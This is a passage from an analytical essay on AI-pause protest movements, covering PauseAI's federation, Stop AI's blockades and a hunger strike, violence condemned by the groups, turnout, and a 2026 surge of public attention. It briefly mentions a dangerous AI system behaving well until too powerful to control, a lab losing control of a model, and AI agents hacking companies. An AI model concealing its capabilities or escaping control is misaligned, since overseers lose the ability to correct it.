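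This argument is sensible, but it leaves PauseAI relying on other groups for disruption, with little influence over how they carry it out. Da Rui and Fournes accept Moyer's view that movements tend to stall when one role is missing, and they say that the roles need each other. But they also identify the Rebels in this field with general anti-AI sentiment, are wary of its "occasionally violence-infused ethos," and refuse to ally with anyone whose tactics they expect to undermine their aims.

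For growth, da Rui and Fournes rely on the political scientist Hahrie Han, who distinguishes between developing members into leaders and getting them to attend a single event. In their version, which they call recursive organizing, a chapter leader trains people who then train others. They also cite Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign that sent volunteers to Mississippi. Nearly all the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went mostly had more organizing experience and closer ties to other participants than those who withdrew did.

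In the Englers' terms, most of this is structure-based organizing attached to one worldwide demand. The Englers treat Occupy Wall Street as a model whirlwind, but someone replying on PauseAI's behalf to a commenter gave it as an example of what PauseAI is trying to avoid, because its participants shared a grievance but had no clear demand.

PauseAI's treatment of its own demand resembles the Englers' idea of a symbolic demand, though da Rui and Fournes don't cite the Englers for it. They describe the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and say they would back a better means if one appeared. They organize around the pause because a movement needs a single demand that people can grasp. In a later comment, Fournes called the constituency "the real product of our work."

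### The federation compared with movement DNA

On March 26, 2026, PauseAI adopted a charter that makes it a federation of local groups and chapters with a common mission, values and message (PauseAI, 2026). Each chapter also adopts PauseAI's public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. It can add to these documents but cannot contradict them, and it decides almost everything else for itself. This structure clearly resembles movement DNA, but da Rui and Fournes do not credit the Englers for it and compare the federation to an octopus, which has most of its neurons in its arms.

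PauseAI keeps much more control over its name than Extinction Rebellion did. A new PauseAI group needs approval from its country's chapter or from the global organizing director, and the global organization can take the name away from a chapter that drifts. Local groups pass regional press inquiries to their national teams, which refer the important ones to the communications director. These rules make it easier to remove a group that turns violent or abandons the message, but they might be too slow for a whirlwind.

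The timing also differs, since PauseAI wrote its charter almost three years after it launched. None of the documents that da Rui and Fournes list for every chapter is a plan for escalation or for handling a sudden crowd. Movimiento Cosecha's principles guided its organizers' decisions at Logan Airport, whereas PauseAI's rules mainly cover what its chapters may say and who may speak for them.

PauseAI has a rapid-response system to prepare for trigger events. By mid-2026 it had used the system once, in response to Anthropic's release of the AI model Claude Mythos. It sent its network a message about the release, and da Rui and Fournes report that many volunteers found the message useful for understanding and explaining the issue. They don't report any new members or protests as a result. PauseAI's ability to use a trigger event to mobilize people was therefore almost untested before the much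 larger surge of public attention in September 2026.

Absorption, or bringing new recruits into the organization, could be the tighter limit. About 200 people apply to volunteer with PauseAI each month, and da Rui and Fournes admit that newcomers arrive faster than the federation as a whole can take them in. Its main training events are its PauseCon conferences. One in Brussels in February 2026 trained about 80 people from 15 countries, and within weeks some of them had founded a Belgian chapter. PauseAI France, the strongest chapter, has more than a hundred paying members and its own staff, and it started ten local groups in about six months. These are good results for a small organization, though far short of Otpor's mass training.

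By mid-2026, PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and had enough money to last until October. It asked for $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, or $3.5 million to expand in every area. Fournes later said that a donation should add two months, and that PauseAI would go back to relying on volunteers if funding ran out.

### Stop AI's plan

Stop AI wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently and to destroy every existing general-purpose model at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. In its written proposal, Stop AI cites Erica Chenoweth's research and plans to bring 3.5 percent of the US population, about 12 million people, into peaceful protest. Its organizers know that the figure comes from campaigns against tyrannical governments, but they argue that the American government is tyrannical because it refuses to protect people from AI. That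 argument doesn't show that the figure applies to a policy campaign in a democracy.

The proposal also contains a quite different plan that, if it worked, would make the 12 million people unnecessary. Stop AI credits Just Stop Oil with using roadblocks and barricades to end new oil and gas licenses in Britain, with far less than 1 percent of the population taking part. The Labour Party had campaigned on that policy before it took office in 2024, so Just Stop Oil deserves at most some of the credit. Stop AI concludes from Just Stop Oil's example that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of human-level AI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centers.

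The proposal's account of its strategy does not mention the Englers, and no interview, post or reading list has turned up in which a Stop AI organizer cites them. Any influence they had probably came through the British climate groups. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, by the group's critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt, quotes an October 2024 post that names Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion as inspirations. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Morgan (2026) that members of Extinction Rebellion were mentoring the group. But the plan to barricade companies until they stop is closer to Roger Hallam's theory than to the Englers'.

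### Blockades and a hunger strike

Stop AI blocked the road outside OpenAI's San Francisco office on September 12, 2024, and the entrance on September 24 and October 21. Its organizers planned to return after each release until a court kept them in jail, then argue at trial that they had broken the law to prevent a greater harm. On February 22, 2025, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's Office, members chained and padlocked OpenAI's front door. Police cut the chain and arrested three people.

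The group hoped to use the trial to put the risk of extinction before a jury. In November 2025 its public defender's office served a subpoena on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater, which made national news. A jury convicted Kaufmyn, who is 68, on four counts, including trespassing and unlawful assembly, according to Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026).

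These actions required more and more sacrifice from participants, as the Englers recommend, but there is little sign that the actions drew in many others. Techdirt cites a count of four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers. San Francisco police arrested people without creating the kind of scene that had helped Occupy, and OpenAI mostly left the matter to the courts.

Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 amid internal disputes, although the group later said it had removed him. On September 1 he began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, taking vitamins and electrolytes. Two other people fasted outside AI companies' offices that month, including the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi at Google DeepMind in London. Several news outlets covered the strike, but neither company responded.

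In *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, an interview from that month, Reichstadter cited the children's march in Birmingham, which he said "changed the public perception of an entire country" and led directly to the Civil Rights Act. He understood the role of sacrifice in the Birmingham campaign, but that campaign also depended on large numbers of people and a brutal police response. Reichstadter was sitting alone on a folding chair, which made him much easier to ignore. Still, he inspired Trazzi, who later organized the San Francisco marches of 2026, so the strike may have had more effect on later protests than on Anthropic.

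### The expulsion of Sam Kirchner

Stop AI had promised in its proposal never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who did. The most serious test of that promise came from Kirchner, one of the group's founders. In the fall of 2025 the members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted to talk less about extinction and more about AI's other harms. Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting that November. He came back to ask for the group's money, and when Hall refused, Kirchner hit him several times in the head. According to Hall, Kirchner said that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me."

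Stop AI expelled Kirchner, told the police, warned the AI companies and published an account of what had happened. On November 21 its members found his home unlocked and empty, and he missed a court hearing the same day. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after callers told police that he had threatened to murder people there. Stop AI's members said they knew of no specific threat. As of April 2026 he was still missing.

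Stop AI kept its promise to condemn violence, and did so quickly, though doing so did it some harm. Nonviolent discipline also requires preparing people so that they don't reach the point of violence, and Stop AI had been careless about this. Techdirt quotes a September 2024 post by Reichstadter, who wrote that if people treated AI developers with precautions in proportion to the danger, many "would have a bullet put through their head." Kaufmyn told Morgan she could see that Kirchner was depressed, but found him too guarded to help. The group began building a stronger internal culture, with Extinction Rebellion's help, only after he disappeared, whereas the Englers would have had it do so before the first blockade.

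PauseAI's stricter rules do not remove this risk either, because its online forum is open to the public. In April 2026 police accused 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama of trying to firebomb Altman's home. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's server over two years, none of which explicitly called for violence, according to PauseAI. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting there after being told it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

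### Turnout

Only a handful of people came to PauseAI's first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels in May 2023. By early 2025, its British chapter had not yet drawn 50 people to a protest. PauseAI describes a demonstration outside Google DeepMind's London office that June as its biggest up to that point.

The London march of February 28, 2026, was several times larger. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people marching from OpenAI's office to Google's and Meta's, while its partner Pull the Plug, which campaigns against the present harms of AI, estimated 500. Hallam had announced Pull the Plug's launch earlier that month. PauseAI's organizers thought the two groups had turned out in about equal numbers, so perhaps half the crowd had come mainly for a pause. Da Rui and Fournes say that at the citizens' assembly after the march, people who had come because of current harms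 also ended up supporting a pause.

Counts differ more widely for San Francisco, where Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, marched past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on March 21, 2026. Campbell's *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (2026) reported "dozens" of protesters, while Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reported nearly 200. One of the speakers estimated about 150 in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*. Stop AI's target of 3.5 percent of Americans is about 80,000 times the speaker's estimate.

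The same speaker noticed that, despite all the flyers, almost everyone at the march personally knew someone else who was going. This fits PauseAI's theory of recruitment well. It also means the march was not a whirlwind, which would have drawn mostly strangers.

Stop the AI Race marched again on July 11, from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's. Reliable figures for that march are hard to find. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, describes one newcomer who would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. He came because he admired the demand that the head of every major AI lab publicly commit to pausing if all the others credibly do the same.

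## Whether the model suits AI risk

Most of the people who marched in Birmingham or Belgrade had felt the harm they were protesting. PauseAI and Stop AI have to mobilize people against a predicted harm, because what they fear most has not happened yet. The Englers' model might still work for them, but several of its assumptions are harder to meet.

### Waiting for a trigger event

A useful AI trigger event would have to be frightening enough to mobilize people and mild enough to leave time to act. Philosophers have debated such "warning shots", accidents that reveal the danger without ending in catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne proposed in 2025 that work to prevent AI accidents could backfire, because a public that never sees an accident will never support a ban. They suggested it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win a ban.

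Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that this would work. Companies can pass off a small accident as a glitch they know how to fix, and after a very large one it may be too late. A dangerous system might also behave well until it was too powerful to control, in which case there would be no warning.

Sterri and Skjelbred also object on ethical grounds. The strategy of letting accidents happen exposes people to serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come and may turn out to be unnecessary, and they find no argument in the original proposal that would justify this. The objection is strong, but PauseAI doesn't propose this strategy. A group can press for safer systems and still be ready to organize when one fails. It would probably have to press for them, since, as Sterri and Skjelbred point out, a group that did nothing to prevent an accident will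 have trouble using it to make a convincing case.

Sterri and Skjelbred's own alternative is unrest over lost jobs, which are harder to dismiss as a glitch and would bring in labor unions. They think such unrest depends on how quickly AI displaces workers. If it happens gradually, governments can placate workers with small concessions, and many will blame themselves for not retraining. So Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that campaigners might do best, for now, to support faster automation. They admit that this is ethically dubious, and that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power and make an international ban less likely. The strategy therefore seems ill suited to a movement that wants a treaty.

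European protests against genetically modified (GM) crops suggest that a trigger event doesn't have to be a disaster or even closely related to the issue. In March 1996, the mad cow disease scandal broke and the first GM crops arrived in Europe. Dolly the cloned sheep followed in February 1997. Neither mad cow disease nor Dolly had any logical connection to GM food, but press coverage grew quickly and turned hostile while activists stepped up their campaigns. From 1996 to 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Supermarkets dropped GM ingredients, several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, and by June 1999 new approvals had stopped. Most of the protests were small, and none seems to have drawn tens of thousands of people.

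AI campaigners have a harder task than anti-GM campaigners did. GM food offered shoppers very little, while many people use AI every day and like it. The anti-GM campaigners had Green parties in government, and each country could ban a crop without waiting for a treaty. Supermarkets also feared losing customers, whereas AI companies have been willing to lose money for years. The anti-GM victory was also regional, since by 2018 European farmers grew almost no GM crops but American farmers planted more than 70 million hectares of them. An AI pause that stopped development in Europe but not in the United States would fail at its main purpose.

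In June 2025, AI seemed to have had no trigger event. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, written for Waging Nonviolence by a member of the research group Social Change Lab, found that grievances about AI were scattered and that most people were "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it." It noted that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had warned about the end of humanity and the news had moved on. It also argued that trigger events mostly amplify movements that already exist.

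Accidents had become common by the summer of 2026, but they drew few protesters. On August 10, Sanders (2026), the Vermont senator, complained in a letter to the heads of three AI companies that OpenAI had lost control of a model in July and that AI had been used to create new viruses. The same day, according to Common Dreams (2026), just over 30 students protested at OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington, and police arrested several of them. AI risk did not become front-page news until a resignation a month later.

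### Years of small protests

PauseAI assumes that a movement has to exist before its opportunity comes. Activists and skeptics have argued on AI safety forums about whether small protests help to build one. An organizer of the San Francisco protests maintained that small protests are the only way to get to big ones, and that crowds that look spontaneous nearly always follow years of organizing. The organizer's own protests had stayed at 25 to 40 people.

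One critic had taken part in campaigns against an American internet copyright bill and a costly rail project in Germany. The critic remembered both starting fairly big, growing for about a month and then shrinking, without months of small protests beforehand. The critic concluded that a protest movement that goes many months without growing probably won't start growing, and that early failures might even make the public a little harder to interest later.

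Others answered that the rail protesters could draw on a long history of environmental protest in southern Germany. They also pointed to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, after which Germany's existing environmental movement helped bring about mass protests, while countries without such a movement saw far less protest. This is a good reply, but it is a better argument for experienced organizers and networks than for small protests. On that view, PauseAI's chapters and training matter more than how many people stood outside an office in 2024.

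Protest turnout has also differed between London and San Francisco. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), PauseAI UK director Joseph Miller says that only two people came to the group's first protest in 2023. The group estimates that attendance then doubled roughly every seven months, reaching about 300 in February 2026. San Francisco organizers held one much larger march in March 2026, but their turnout was back to about two dozen by the fall.

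### Governments that act without being pushed

PauseAI argues that a movement is needed because politicians won't act without pressure from voters. In the replies to da Rui and Fournes, a commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organization, offered the "Fable ban" as a counterexample. The US government imposed the ban with no visible public constituency asking for it.

The ban concerned two Anthropic models released on June 9, 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A few days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep them from all foreign nationals, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. DW reports that the company cut off every customer to be sure of complying. The administration feared that hostile users could get around the models'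 safeguards. It soon let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and by July 1 Fortune (2026) was describing the restrictions as short-lived.

Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without public pressure. But he argued that they won't agree to a lasting international pause without it, because a pause would constrain a powerful industry and conflict with a government's hope of staying ahead. He added that if one executive can act overnight, another can reverse the action just as quickly.

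The details of the ban mostly support him. It lasted less than three weeks, and it restricted who could use two models but didn't stop anyone from developing the next ones. Its purpose was to keep the technology out of foreign hands, which is nearly the opposite of a treaty's. Still, an administration worried about security acted faster than any protest movement could have forced it to. A constituency might matter more for keeping a policy in place than for getting a government to take the first step.

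The CeSIA commenter also suggested cheaper ways to show public support, such as opinion polls, and noted that a statement on superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute had won far more backing than PauseAI's similar one. Fournes replied that the institute spent $17 million in 2024, and that signing a statement takes less commitment than joining an organization and recruiting friends. The Englers would agree with him on the second point, though a good poll might be enough evidence of public support for a legislator deciding how to vote.

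Location is a harder problem because American and Chinese companies build the most capable systems, and PauseAI's federation works in neither country. Another commenter thought its strategy was close to the best available but gave this as the main reason for not donating. The commenter guessed, without evidence, that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if American policymakers pushed for it rather than Australian ones. Australian volunteers replied that their country is on good terms with the United States and trades heavily with China. They added that countries such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Singapore could propose terms that neither power would see as surrender.

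That might help once both governments want a way out, but it does much less to make them want one. In the Englers' model, a movement wins by getting institutions to withdraw their cooperation, and most of the institutions that matter here are American or Chinese. Google DeepMind's London headquarters and the European chip-machine maker ASML are partial exceptions. PauseAI US could pressure Congress, but PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of the US group's leadership about a week before public attention surged.

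### Taking sides

The Englers expect polarization to win a movement more support than it loses. Six psychology experiments on the "activist's dilemma" give reasons to doubt this. Participants read about protest groups that used either moderate tactics or extreme ones, meaning harmful or highly disruptive acts such as blocking a highway or vandalizing property. They supported the groups that used extreme tactics less, whatever the cause and largely regardless of their own politics. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the cause itself less. The researchers concluded that support fell because people who thought the tactics immoral felt less connected to the protesters.

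These results are directly relevant to Stop AI's blockades. But the experiments measured reactions to a short written account, while the Englers' model depends on what happens over months, as news coverage builds and some sympathizers become active. The experiments also didn't test whether an unpopular group helps a more moderate one. Social Change Lab thinks this happened with Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks annoyed the public but made home insulation a much bigger issue. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab says moderate organizations then won policy changes. She also warns that violence can taint a whole movement.

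The attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 was the kind of event she had in mind. It doesn't seem to have done lasting damage to recruitment, since PauseAI UK had its largest influx of supporters five months later. But the accused was not a member of either group, and an attack by an organizer could do much more damage.

Disruption carries a risk peculiar to AI, because blocking AI companies' office doors could drive away sympathetic employees. Many people inside these companies share PauseAI's fears, and some of them are its most persuasive witnesses. The anti-GM campaigners had no allies inside Monsanto, so they lost nothing by destroying its test fields, and field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

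American campaigners also worry about partisan polarization, in which an issue becomes tied to one party. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that this had happened to climate change and that "we need to avoid this outcome at all costs." A president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, so a pause treaty that only one party supported would almost certainly fail. The Englers' bet on polarization looks better for causes that need only a bare majority.

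Other critics expect a mass movement to lose control of its message. The policy writer Anton Leicht, quoted in the same article, predicts that simplistic ideas will come to dominate it and that it will end up promoting unworkable proposals. Replying to da Rui and Fournes, one commenter relayed a related fear that industry would take over the political will a movement had created, citing the Interstate Commerce Commission, a railroad regulator that in this telling ended up serving the railroads. Another commenter answered that any attempt at regulation runs the same risk, including one negotiated in private. PauseAI replied that a single precise demand is hard to distort, and that members who feel responsible for the movement will notice when somebody tries.

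The London march of February 2026 gives the critics some support. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* quotes Fournes telling the crowd that people with very different concerns had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down." Da Rui and Fournes claimed that the assembly afterward had won people over to a pause, but an attendee who otherwise likes PauseAI disputed this, saying that nobody there seemed to change their mind. The organizing groups had settled on the demand before the march, and those who mentioned extinction already believed in the risk. The attendee also complained that PauseAI's own speaker never mentioned extinction.

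The CeSIA commenter's answer to these worries is probably the best one. The commenter argued that a public movement about AI is coming anyway, over jobs, copyright or something else, and that if PauseAI stays out, nobody in the movement will be talking about catastrophe.

### September to December 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. On September 8 he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." The same day, Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Other insiders soon spoke out, and Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* collects their statements. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement.

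This was a trigger event. In the Englers' model, public pressure usually builds until insiders defect, but here the insiders spoke first and the public reacted. Foot reports that "tens of thousands" signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, after the extinction warnings and news of AI agents hacking companies. "Suddenly the message clicks," Miller said. PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street on September 15, a week after Coxon's statement, and IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) covered the demonstration.

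Far fewer people turned out than signed up:

| Date | Place | Organizers | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 17 | San Francisco, outside a technology conference | Stop the AI Race | about two dozen |
| October 20 | San Francisco, outside OpenAI | Irreplaceable, as part of a national walkout | about two dozen |
| November 21 | London | PauseAI | "hundreds" to about 1,000 |
| December 5 | London | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug | hundreds |

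The September figure comes from Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026), and the October figure from KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). For London, Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026) gives 1,000 in November, while Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* gives "hundreds" for what appears to be the same march. Activists' estimates need particular caution. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer remembers "thousands" at the February march, several times the organizers' count.

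Even the higher November figure, a thousand people, falls short of a whirlwind. If PauseAI UK's protests had kept doubling every seven months, turnout would have grown from February's level to a little over 700 by November without any surge. A thousand people is also at most one in twenty of the "tens of thousands" who had signed up. The march took place more than ten weeks after Coxon's statement, whereas Cosecha's organizers reached Logan Airport within a day or so of the travel ban. PauseAI's September surge brought attention and sign-ups, which are worth having but still far from mass participation.

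The group would have struggled to turn those names into active members, because it already had more newcomers than it could take in and expected to run out of money in October. It nevertheless held its largest march in late November.

Much of the American response went to Irreplaceable, a new organization launched in August under Phil Aroneanu, who co-founded the climate group 350.org, according to Hill Heat's *AI, Climate, and the Future of Work* (2026). KQED reported that Irreplaceable's October 20 walkout reached 50 cities and college campuses. Its 18 listed partners included National Nurses United, the Women's March, Stop the AI Race and the Sunrise Movement, some of whose people had trained with Momentum. Neither PauseAI nor Stop AI was listed. Other organizations also took in many of Birmingham's newcomers in 1963, so the surge may have strengthened the wider movement without bringing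 many people to PauseAI.

Irreplaceable wants a freeze too, but it talks about jobs, electric bills and surveillance as well as extinction. Its *Our Plan* allows until 2027 to build a coalition and until January 1, 2030, to get binding rules. Miller has taken encouragement from the British abolitionists, who changed public opinion quickly but still needed twenty years to end the slave trade. Both schedules may seem too slow to people who expect dangerous AI within a few years.

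The British coalition seems to have weakened since February, when PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together. In the fall they led separate marches from the BBC to Downing Street, two weeks apart. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to protest about misinformation, copyright, privacy and data centers, and asked for regulation and democratic oversight without mentioning a pause or extinction. PauseAI's leaders had feared this drift toward general anti-AI feeling, although it happened in a partner organization, not their own.

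The most ambitious bill in Congress predates the surge, so the surge can't have prompted it. On September 3, five days before Coxon's statement, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their proposal to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. In Britain, according to Anadolu Agency, a parliamentary committee has called for an AI law and an independent regulator to protect human rights, but not for a halt to development.
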